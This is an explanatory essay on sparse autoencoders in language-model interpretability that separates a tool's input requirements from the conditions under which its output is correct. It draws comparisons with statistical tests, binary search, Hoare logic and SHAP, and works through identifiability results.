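# What an interpretability tool needs as input, and what must be true for it to work

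## Sparse autoencoders and the question of a different learning paradigm

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one to break those numbers into parts that a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually apply it to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. These models all learned in broadly the same way, by gradient descent with backpropagation. Whether SAEs would work on systems that learn differently depends on two easily confused requirements: what the tool needs as input, and what must be true of a system for the tool's output to be correct.

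### Activations, neurons and features

When a language model processes a token, each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on another. The numbers a layer computes for one input are its activations, written as a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, where $d$ is the layer's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small open models whose main channel between layers has widths of 512 and 1,024.

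A neuron is a single coordinate of such a vector, and the obvious way to study a network is to look for what makes each neuron fire. This sometimes works in image classifiers, where some neurons fire for curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image model has a neuron that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that fire for unrelated things are called polysemantic.

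What researchers would like to find instead are features: properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in Korean. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried three. They wrote with the last in mind, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, while admitting that it is slightly circular. They also proposed that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has direction $g_i$, then

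$$x \approx \sum_i a_i g_i$$

A direction can run slantwise across many coordinates at once, so a feature need not have a neuron to itself.

This makes room for superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has coordinates by using overlapping directions. Similarly, a hotel desk with ten lamps could signal 120 rooms by assigning each room a different set of three lamps, since ten lamps yield exactly 120 such sets. When one guest rings, three lamps come on and the clerk knows the room. Each lamp lights up for 36 unrelated rooms, so anyone who studied the lamps one at a time would find them as baffling as the neuron for citations and Korean. The scheme relies on guests rarely ringing together. If two ring at once, as many as six lamps come on, and six lit lamps include the sets for twenty different rooms.

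A network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, and features along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only a little. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposites. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

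It is not settled whether large language models work like this. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in such models as a hypothesis, and they note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show why with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for the first two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although no directions overlap. Whatever the cause of polysemanticity,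 individual neurons are the wrong unit to read. But the cause matters a good deal for sparse autoencoders, because their design assumes many sparse features along overlapping directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To build a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run the network over a large body of text and record the activation vector at one chosen layer for each token. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion such vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The autoencoder learns to decompose each vector into components and reconstruct it from them.

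Its first half, the encoder, computes $m$ new numbers from $x$, with $m$ usually several times $d$:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each $z_i$ is the activation of one hidden unit. Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072 of these units and focused on a version with 4,096, eight for every neuron. They call the units features. In the OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) call them latents. "Latents" is the safer word because a hidden unit may not match anything the network represents.

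The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $v_i$, one for each latent, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i$$

The directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ make up the dictionary. The formula deliberately resembles the earlier sum over features. If the method works, the $v_i$ are the network's own directions $g_i$ and the $z_i$ are the strengths $a_i$.

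Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make this loss small on average:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with enough latents could copy the coordinates of $x$ straight through and reveal nothing. With it, every active latent costs something, and the cheapest good reconstruction uses few of them. (The directions $v_i$ have to have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could make every $z_i$ tiny and every $v_i$ long, and escape the penalty with just as many latents active.)

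An example with a single latent shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose $c$ is zero and $x$ has strength $s$ along $v_1$ and no other component. The loss is then $(s - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1$, which is smallest at $z_1 = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore sets weak latents to zero, as intended, but it also makes strong ones too small by $\lambda/2$, an error known as shrinkage.

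Gao and colleagues avoid it with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. They drop the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term that stops latents from becoming permanently inactive. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

These dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with about 34 million on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 of those latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But roughly 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million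 tokens.

A sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of latents, and someone has to name each one. The usual way is to look up the texts on which the latent is most active. For latent 31,164,353 of the Claude dictionary, those texts concern the Golden Gate Bridge. When there are thousands or millions of latents, people use a language model to name them. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a model reads samples of text on which the latent is active and writes a description. A model then predicts from the description how active the latent will be on other samples, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's score. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries are a fair sample of the results. The best score, 0.57, went to a latent for the number 5 that also fired weakly for personal names and some nouns. The worst, −0.11, went to a latent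 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", a label with no predictive value.

Researchers can also test a latent's name by editing the network's activations. When Cunningham and colleagues subtracted the contribution of a latent that fires on apostrophes, the predicted probability of "s" fell the most, as one would expect after "let'".

None of these steps uses any information about how the network acquired its parameters. The loss contains the activations, the autoencoder's own parameters and $\lambda$. The autoencoder learns by gradient descent (Bricken and colleagues used Adam, a standard variety), but the network under study stays frozen throughout, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. Bricken and colleagues fitted the dictionary without using the activations' effect on the network's output, which they used only afterwards to check the latents.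 Templeton and colleagues worked on Claude 3 Sonnet after fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but report that the method also works on the model before fine-tuning.

The closest thing to an exception is Bricken and colleagues' reason for choosing an autoencoder. More powerful algorithms exist for the same problem, but they worried that these might recover features that the network itself cannot use. An SAE closely resembles one of the network's own layers, so it should be about as able to separate features. This argument is about architecture, so it would apply equally to a network of the same design that had learned in another way. The procedure can run even if the latents don't match real features. Whether they match depends on the features being sparse, with only a few active at a time, and represented as directions.

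### From natural images to language models

The idea behind SAEs comes from the study of vision. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) argued that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to patterns at a particular place, angle and scale because they form a code that describes natural images with few elements active at a time. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires. Cunningham's group and Anthropic's independently applied the approach to language models and published within weeks of each other in 2023. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 followed in 2024. Google DeepMind then applied SAEs to its open Gemma 2 models (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *Sparse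 Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of language processing.

Doubts about SAEs have grown as their use has spread. Barez and colleagues call SAEs a standard tool, but one with systematic failures that undermine the claims people make with it. The results that Lamsiyah and colleagues collect include a test of how well editing a model's activations can make it answer in a chosen language. Editing with the difference between two averages of the raw activations scored 84.5, while the same technique applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the autoencoder. Still, one would hope for a better score from the latents if the SAE had found the model's own units.

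### Other ways for a network to learn

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter in a network would change the error on the current examples. It does this by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Other learning rules include evolutionary search, local learning rules and predictive coding. Evolutionary search makes many random variants of a network, keeps the ones that perform best and varies those again, without using gradients. Local learning rules change each connection using only signals available at that connection, such as the activity of the two units it joins, which many neuroscientists find more plausible for a brain. Networks of spiking units with rules of this kind have learned codes for natural images in which the units respond to the same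 features as simple cells in the visual cortex. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and the connections change to reduce the prediction errors. None of these has yet produced a leading language model.

A learning paradigm is the combination of data, architecture, objective and learning rule that produces a system. A new paradigm might replace only the learning rule, backpropagation, or it might change all four parts. Nearly all SAE research on language models concerns systems from a single paradigm, so it is unclear whether this work would still be useful if AI were built another way.

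## Two kinds of dependence: what a tool reads and what must be true

An input requirement is anything a researcher must supply before a tool can run. A success condition is anything that must be true of the system under study for the tool's output to be correct. For a sparse autoencoder, activation vectors are an input requirement, and the sparsity of the network's features is a success condition. If the features aren't sparse, the autoencoder still produces an output, and it may look just like a correct one.

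Let $S$ be a system, $r(S)$ the record a researcher takes from it, and $T$ the tool, a function that returns an output for every record in its domain. The input requirement is that $r(S)$ exists and lies in the domain of $T$. To define success, we also need a question about $S$ with a true answer $A(S)$. A success condition is a property $C$ such that, whenever $S$ has $C$, the output $T(r(S))$ matches $A(S)$, at least approximately and with high probability.

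A tool's input requirement concerns only the record, but its success conditions can concern anything about the system, including facts that leave no trace in the record. Success conditions also depend on the question. A researcher might ask only whether a few latents at a time can rebuild a layer's activations, and a successful reconstruction by the autoencoder is enough to show that they can. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states a more ambitious aim, which is that the learned features would ideally match the linear representations the model actually uses. Achieving that requires much more to be true of the model.

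### The same distinction in statistics and programming

A t-test can check whether the average of a sample differs from an expected value. It returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work. According to *Student's t-Test*, R's manual page, the test needs "a (non-empty) numeric vector of data values" and little else. But the p-value is valid only if the numbers are independent draws from the population of interest.

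Lazic (2010) gives an example in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* with two rats from a population whose true average is 50. A researcher measures each rat ten times and enters all twenty numbers into a test. The p-value is 0.00000027, so the researcher concludes that the population average is below 50. But the twenty numbers provide only two independent pieces of information, one per rat. A test on the two rats' averages gives a p-value of 0.287, which does not support that conclusion. If the same twenty numbers had come from twenty rats, the first p-value would have been valid. No function that receives only the list of numbers can distinguish the two cases, because the list is the same in both.

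This mistake is common. Lazic reports that with ten observations in each of two groups and a correlation of 0.30 within groups, false positives occur 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. He found the error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, put the share at more than half of published experiments in some fields. People will use a tool on unsuitable data if it runs without an error message.

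Some violations are easier to spot. The R manual compares the whole numbers from 1 to 10 with those from 7 to 20 and gets a p-value of about 0.00002. Adding the number 200 to the second list raises it to 0.12. Anyone who looks at the list will notice the 200, but nobody can tell from twenty numbers alone that they came from two rats.

A type signature specifies what kind of data a function accepts. Java's `binarySearch` accepts an array of any objects and an object to look for. The official description, quoted in the bug report OpenJDK's *javadoc for java.util.Arrays.binarySearch(Object[],Object) is unclear* (1999), also requires the array to be in ascending order; otherwise "the results are undefined". The function compares the target with the middle item, discards the half where the target can't be if the array is sorted, and repeats. In a search for 5 in the unsorted list 7, 1, 9, 3, 5,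 the middle item, 9, is too large, so the function discards everything from there on, including the 5, and reports that there is no 5. A search for 9 succeeds immediately, so a tool can still be right when its success condition fails, but its results are unreliable.

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, built a logic around this distinction. He wrote

$$P\,\{Q\}\,R$$

to mean that if $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, then $R$ is true when it finishes. He called conditions such as $P$ "preconditions of successful use". Whether the program finishes at all is a separate matter, which the notation leaves aside. For a sparse autoencoder, $Q$ is the training procedure, $R$ is the claim that the latents match the network's features, and $P$ is the claim that those features are sparse, linear and few at a time relative to the layer's width. The type signature is only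 "a list of vectors".

One of Hoare's rules is that if $P$ is enough to guarantee $R$, so is anything that implies $P$. A tool therefore has many success conditions, some stricter than necessary. A proof that a method works under some condition does not show that the method fails when that condition is false.

### Where the learning rule comes in

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from a distribution over vectors. The network's learning rule affects what the autoencoder outputs only through that distribution. If an evolved network and one trained by backpropagation produced the same distribution of activations, autoencoders trained on them would learn the same dictionary, apart from random variation between training runs.

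The learning rule can affect whether sparse autoencoders work, but only by helping to determine the distribution. In the same way, your diet affects the reading on your bathroom scale only by changing your weight.

One can draw this as three boxes in a row, labelled "learning rule", "representation" and "success", with an arrow from each box to the next. The representation covers both the activations and the features that the network uses. No arrow runs straight from the learning rule to success. If we hold the representation fixed, changing the rule has no effect on success, and statisticians say that success is conditionally independent of the rule given the representation. Unconditional independence is a much stronger claim: changing the rule would have to leave the chance of success the same with nothing held fixed. The chance of success under a given rule is

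$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{rule}) = \sum_{\text{representations}} \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{representation}) \, \Pr(\text{representation} \mid \text{rule})$$

Conditional independence is what lets us leave the rule out of the first factor. It is still there in the second.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose autoencoders succeed on 80% of networks with sparse features and 10% of networks with dense ones, whatever the learning rule. If rule A produces sparse features 90% of the time and rule B 20% of the time, autoencoders succeed on 73% of rule A's networks and 24% of rule B's. A researcher who compared only networks with sparse features would find no difference between the rules. Two real learning rules might produce equally sparse features, in which case switching between them would do no harm, but we would have to study the rules to find that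 out, because we can't infer it from the autoencoder's input requirements.

The middle box has to include the features that the network uses, because the activations may not reveal them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. For example, a layer might represent red or blue squares and circles. The network might compute with "red" and "square" separately, or with a single feature for "red square", and the activations could be the same either way. In the discussion below the post, a co-author argues that training an autoencoder on a single layer cannot show which description the network uses, because the network need not use the sparsest one. As with the two rats, two networks could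 then have identical activations and get identical dictionaries, with the dictionary right for one and wrong for the other.

Several commenters thought the title too strong. One pointed out that researchers can edit a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. Someone replied that a direction close to a true feature would also pass this test. Another commenter would be content to know that a network represents red squares, even if it handles colour and shape separately. I think this second objection, about usefulness, is fair, but it changes the question to one with a weaker success condition. Whether the dictionary matches the network's own features remains open.

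### What a sparse autoencoder needs as input

People often say that sparse autoencoders need only activations. In practice they need a good deal more.

The activations must be vectors of a fixed length. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as a modern form of a signal-processing method, with activations as the signal, so in principle any source of such vectors would work. Some systems need an extra step to produce them. A layer of an image network gives a set of numbers for every position in the picture. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) averages over positions to get one vector per image, which loses information about where things are. A system whose internal state grew as it worked would need a similar compromise.

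The sample has to be large. *Gemma Scope* (2024) presents more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes) and used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Larger dictionaries needed more data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists 4 billion tokens for about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for about a million. A system that produced one vector per second would take about 127 years to produce 4 billion. Small studies use far less data.

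Someone also has to decide which vectors to leave out. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Gemma Scope dictionaries exclude the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Another collection, Qwen Scope, filters out unusually large activations but does not specify the threshold, so the paper tested 5, 10 and 20 times the typical size. Researchers learned about such oddities by studying language models for years, and they would have to start again with a new kind of system.

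Each coordinate has to keep its meaning, because the encoder multiplies it by a fixed weight. If two coordinates swapped roles, the latents would respond to the wrong things. The activations must also be scaled as they were in training. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares autoencoders for OthelloGPT, a small network that models the board game Othello. Some were trained on raw activations and others on activations with the mean subtracted and the scale adjusted, so each one needed activations in its own format. If the network is frozen, researchers only have to keep track of which format each autoencoder needs. If a system kept learning while in use, its activations could gradually stop matching what the autoencoder learned, and researchers would have to keep retraining the autoencoder.

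The researcher must also choose the settings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the size of the dictionary is a choice, distinct from the unknown number of features. The OthelloGPT study trained eight types of autoencoder on the same layer, with 8,192 latents each. At each type's default settings, the average number of active latents ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 across the types. So one can't infer how many features are present at once from how many latents fire.

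Finally, someone has to be able to interpret the results. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors examined 30 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, reading the 20 texts on which each latent was most active and some on which it was less active. They warned that they might miss more abstract features. The autoencoder can run without a reader, but the results are then of no use. This method works because the network's inputs are texts that people understand. It would be much less useful for a system whose inputs were, say, raw radio signals.

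Some variants need still more. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, modified the TopK rule. Let $\ell(x)$ be the network's prediction error as a function of the activation vector. Their version keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values of

$$z_i \left(1 + \beta \, |v_i \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)|\right)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_x \ell(x)$ measures how the error responds to small changes in the activations, and $\beta$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. The rule favours latents whose directions matter to the network's predictions. Olmo and colleagues had found that changes of equal size could differ a thousandfold in their effect, depending on direction, whereas an ordinary autoencoder treats all errors of equal size alike. On GPT-2 small, adding a latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of the words most associated with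 it over five times as much, on average, as with ordinary TopK latents.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) passes the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and trains the autoencoder to preserve the network's output, so this method needs the whole network in working order. The sparse shift autoencoders in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) take differences between pairs of activation vectors as input, so the researcher has to supply pairs.

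A researcher can compute a network's gradients if its operations are smooth, even if the network evolved rather than learned by gradient descent. This is harder for a spiking network, because a unit that either fires or doesn't has no useful gradient. The variants that use gradients or outputs therefore run on fewer systems than an ordinary autoencoder, but they depend less on the assumption that the structure of the activations alone shows what the network uses.

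### The dispute over "model-agnostic"

*A case for model agnostic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "model-agnostic" only for methods that treat a system as a black box. These methods need no activations or gradients and assume nothing about the system's architecture, so it could be a neural network, a set of water-filled pipes or a person following instructions. They all work by changing the input and observing the output. For example, one can alter parts of a photograph in turn and record how much each change affects the score for "dog". The post was motivated mainly by the worry that dangerous AI might have an architecture that current interpretability methods won't transfer to. Leap Labs, an interpretability startup, made a similar point when it launched in 2023: "Future-proof methods make minimal assumptions about model architectures and data types."

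A commenter on the LessWrong post objected to the terminology. He saw no reason why a method must be black-box to work on new architectures, and expected that alignment would need methods that look inside and still generalise. Someone replied that if you look inside, you are assuming something specific is there, so you are no longer agnostic. Another comment was that you can describe any system as a Turing machine, an abstract model of computation, but that it is very hard to say anything useful at that level of generality.

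A sparse autoencoder reads activations, so it fails the black-box definition of "model-agnostic", but it may meet the broader one. I prefer the broader definition because what a tool reads is a separate question from how widely it works. Under either definition, though, readers can easily mistake "makes no assumptions about architecture" for "makes no assumptions".

Hoare described a similar problem with "machine-independent" programming languages. Large programs in these languages often relied by accident on some property of a particular computer, and moving them to another led to expensive surprises. For instance, when a sum exceeded the largest number a computer could hold, some computers kept the largest number and others wrapped round to zero. A program that relied on wrapping would run on both kinds but give correct results only on computers that wrapped. Hoare proposed stating the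 property as an explicit precondition, so that programmers could confidently move the program to any computer with that property.

LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools for explaining individual predictions, have hidden preconditions of this kind. Both are model-agnostic in the black-box sense. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are a model's inputs, and the payout is the model's prediction for one case minus its average prediction. For any set of inputs, SHAP considers the average prediction given only their values. An input's contribution is how much this average changes when the input joins the set, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join.

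The difficulty lies in "given only their values". If we know a person's height but not their weight, we should average over the weights of people of that height. Kernel SHAP, a common version of the method, instead takes weights from training cases of any height, which is valid only if height and weight are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, say that inputs in real data are very rarely independent, and that Kernel SHAP may give a completely wrong answer when they are highly dependent.

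For example, suppose two inputs are always equal and average zero, and the model's prediction is the first input. When both are 1, you can work out the prediction from either one, so each should get a contribution of one half. Kernel SHAP gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Someone who only wanted to know which inputs appear in the model's formula would prefer Kernel SHAP's answer, so whether the tool works again depends on the question being asked.

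Aas and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP on simulated data for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. With three inputs and a linear model, it did well when the inputs were independent. Once the correlation between them exceeded 0.05, every alternative that allowed for dependence did better. This setup is very simple, so the trouble doesn't come from a complicated model.

LIME makes many altered copies of a case, queries the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. In its usual form for tables of data, it alters each column separately, so it too can query the model about combinations that never occur. Its formula is also reliable only near the original case. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a dolphin classifier that relies on the blue background when the animal is in water and on the animal's shape otherwise.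 For a photograph of a dolphin at sea, LIME could correctly identify the background as important. But that explanation would be wrong as a general account of how the classifier recognises dolphins, and more queries around the same photograph might not reveal the mistake.

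## Sparse features, few active at once

The hotel's lamp code works only because guests rarely ring together, and a sparse autoencoder similarly needs a network in which few features are present on any one input. To state the condition exactly, take the earlier sum over features for a layer of width $d$ with $m$ features, with directions $g_j$ of length one and strengths $a_j \ge 0$:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j g_j,$$

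where at most $k$ of the strengths are above zero on any input. This model takes for granted that every feature is a single direction, which the next section questions.

People sometimes state the condition as "the features must be few relative to the width". That is a slip, because the total $m$ may be far larger than $d$. The number that has to be small is $k$. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, put the requirement at roughly

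$$d \ge C\, k \log(m/k),$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the method and on how much error we tolerate. A counting argument explains the logarithm. There are about $(em/k)^k$ ways to choose $k$ features out of $m$, and the logarithm of that number is $k\log(m/k) + k$. If each coordinate of $x$ carries a limited amount of information, the number of coordinates has to grow at about that rate.

With $k = 40$ features active at a time, increasing the total number of features $m$ from 16,000 to 16 million only slightly more than doubles the width required. Keeping $m$ at 16,000 and increasing $k$ from 40 to 80 raises the width by 77%. A thousandfold increase in $m$ therefore requires about as much extra width as raising $k$ from 40 to about 100.

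### Reading a code and learning a dictionary

If we already know the directions $g_j$, we only have to find the code for each $x$, meaning which features are present and how strongly. A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the directions from the activations alone. This is harder, and the data must meet more conditions for it to work.

The features must occur in varied combinations. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum, and no method can separate them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word works well until the person sees a tree on its own and has to add a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better once each sometimes appears without the other.

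*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* states the sparsity condition formally, in terms of two inputs picked at random. For every feature, there must be some chance that it is the only feature the two inputs share. For every pair of features, there must also be some chance that one input has the first, the other has the second, and the inputs share no features.

Varied combinations do not help if $k$ is too large for the width. The smallest example is a layer of width two with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose first that only one feature is present at a time, so the activations lie on three rays from the origin. A dictionary that reconstructs every point with one active latent must have a direction along each ray, so if it has three latents, their directions must be those of the three features.

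Now suppose that two features are present at a time, in all combinations and at all strengths. Features 1 and 2 together fill the wedge between their directions, and the three such wedges cover the whole plane, so the rays no longer stand out in the data. Any three directions that positively span the plane, meaning that they don't all fit into one half of it, also divide it into three wedges. Every point lies in one of these wedges, so rebuilding it exactly needs at most two latents.

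For instance, we could turn all three directions by 60 degrees, so that each points exactly away from one of the features. An input that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, then activates two latents at strength 1 each. The reconstruction is perfect and never requires more than two latents, but no latent matches any feature.

If we knew the true directions, we could still find the code in this second case, because each point lies in only one of the true wedges (or on the ray between two of them). Activations that are not enough to learn the dictionary can therefore be enough to find the code once the dictionary is known.

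### How many active features the guarantees cover

How badly features can interfere depends on how much their directions overlap. The usual measure is the mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |g_i \cdot g_j|.$$

It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular and one half for the three directions at 120 degrees. A classical guarantee is that no $x$ has two different codes with at most $k$ active features if

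$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

The proof is short. Suppose two such codes gave the same $x$. Let $b_j$ be the difference between their strengths for feature $j$. At most $2k$ of these differences are non-zero, and $\sum_j b_j g_j = 0$. Let $b_i$ be the largest in size. Taking the dot product with $g_i$ gives

$$b_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} b_j \,(g_j \cdot g_i).$$

The right-hand side has at most $2k-1$ non-zero terms, none larger than $\mu|b_i|$, so $1 \le (2k-1)\mu$. Rearranging gives $k \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, which contradicts the condition.

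For the three directions in the plane, the guarantee requires $k < 1.5$, so it covers only one active feature. It doesn't cover two, even though we could read the code in that case, because it also allows negative strengths. The three directions sum to zero, so $g_1 + g_2$ is the same point as $-g_3$.

The guarantee is weak in larger layers too. However cleverly a network arranges its directions, the coherence can't fall below the Welch bound:

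$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

With 3,200 features (as in a simulation described later) and a width of 100, $\mu$ is at least 0.098, and the guarantee covers at most five active features. Adding more features hardly changes this, because the lower bound on $\mu$ levels off at $1/\sqrt{d}$. Even for a layer of width 4,096 with a very large number of features, the guarantee covers at most 32 active at once.

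These are worst-case figures. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of features, and the only thing it uses about the directions is the largest overlap between any two of them. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a less demanding condition, that no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions cancels out to zero. This is enough to make the code unique, since the difference between two codes for the same $x$ would be such a combination. Directions chosen at random in 100 dimensions meet this condition for up to 50 active features. But the code can still be hard to find, because there are far too many sets of 50 features out of 3,200 to check, and a little noise can make two very different codes fit almost equally well. The number of active features a practical method can handle lies somewhere between the worst-case limit and 50.

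Zhou and Klindt also ask whether a trained network would have activations of this kind. They consider a classifier whose correct labels depend on sparse features only through a smaller set of measurements, and assume that these measurements satisfy the condition. If the classifier is wide enough and training reaches the best possible loss, the part of its activations that affects the output also satisfies the condition. Training therefore preserves the property in this ideal case, but the theorem does not show that training creates sparse features where there were none.

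### What a one-step encoder misses

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes each latent in one step, from a single weighted sum of the activations, whereas an ideal method could search for the best code. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out how this one-step encoding limits a simplified autoencoder with no constants or sparsity penalty, which uses the same directions to encode and decode.

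The three directions at 120 degrees are one example. The best autoencoder of this kind has the true features as its directions, so latent $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i \cdot x)$. If only feature 1 is present, at strength $a$, the weighted sums $g_i \cdot x$ are $a$, $-a/2$ and $-a/2$. ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the latents match the true strengths exactly. But if all three features are present, at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0.

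First, the three directions sum to zero, so a strength of 0.3 common to all three cancels out, and $x$ is the same as if the strengths had been 0.4, 0.2 and 0. No encoder could recover the shared 0.3 from $x$. Second, the one-step encoder misses the second feature entirely, although a more careful method could still find 0.4 and 0.2. The one-step encoder's reconstruction error is a quarter of the squared length of $x$.

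Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers every feature when the features are extremely sparse. In their model, each feature is independently absent with probability $S$, and the theorem holds in the limit as $S$ approaches 1, where almost every input with any features has exactly one. For less sparse cases, they propose giving less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix more features.

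The theorem shows that extreme sparsity is enough for recovery, but not that it is necessary, so autoencoders may still work when two features are present. Interference is unusually strong in the example in the plane, where each feature subtracts half its strength from its neighbours. In a wide layer, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular and so interfere little, and a real encoder has a learned constant for each latent that can cancel some of the remaining interference.

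We can improve the encoder by giving it several steps, so that it can correct each latent's estimate for the effect of the others. In the plane, each step after the first could add half of the other latents' current estimates to each latent's original weighted sum, then set negative values to zero. If the true code is 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the first step gives 0.3, 0 and 0, and the second gives 0.3, 0.15 and 0. By the fifth step, the first two latents are at about 0.39 and 0.19.

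*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tests a five-step encoder that learns the size of its corrections. One test used synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in a layer of width 768 and 40 features active at a time, although the coherence guarantee covers at most 15. The researchers trained each type of autoencoder several times and paired up the latents from different runs. For ordinary TopK autoencoders, the average cosine similarity between paired directions was 0.606, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Allowing negative latents raised it to 0.935, which isn't surprising because the synthetic features had negative strengths. The five-step encoder, combined with a loss term that discourages overlap, raised it to 0.999.

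The experiment also shows that an encoder can produce poor codes even when the dictionary is good. With negative latents and a one-step encoder, two runs agreed on only 49% of active latents (those active in both runs divided by those active in either). When the researchers kept the same dictionaries but found the codes with a slower search algorithm, agreement rose to 91%.

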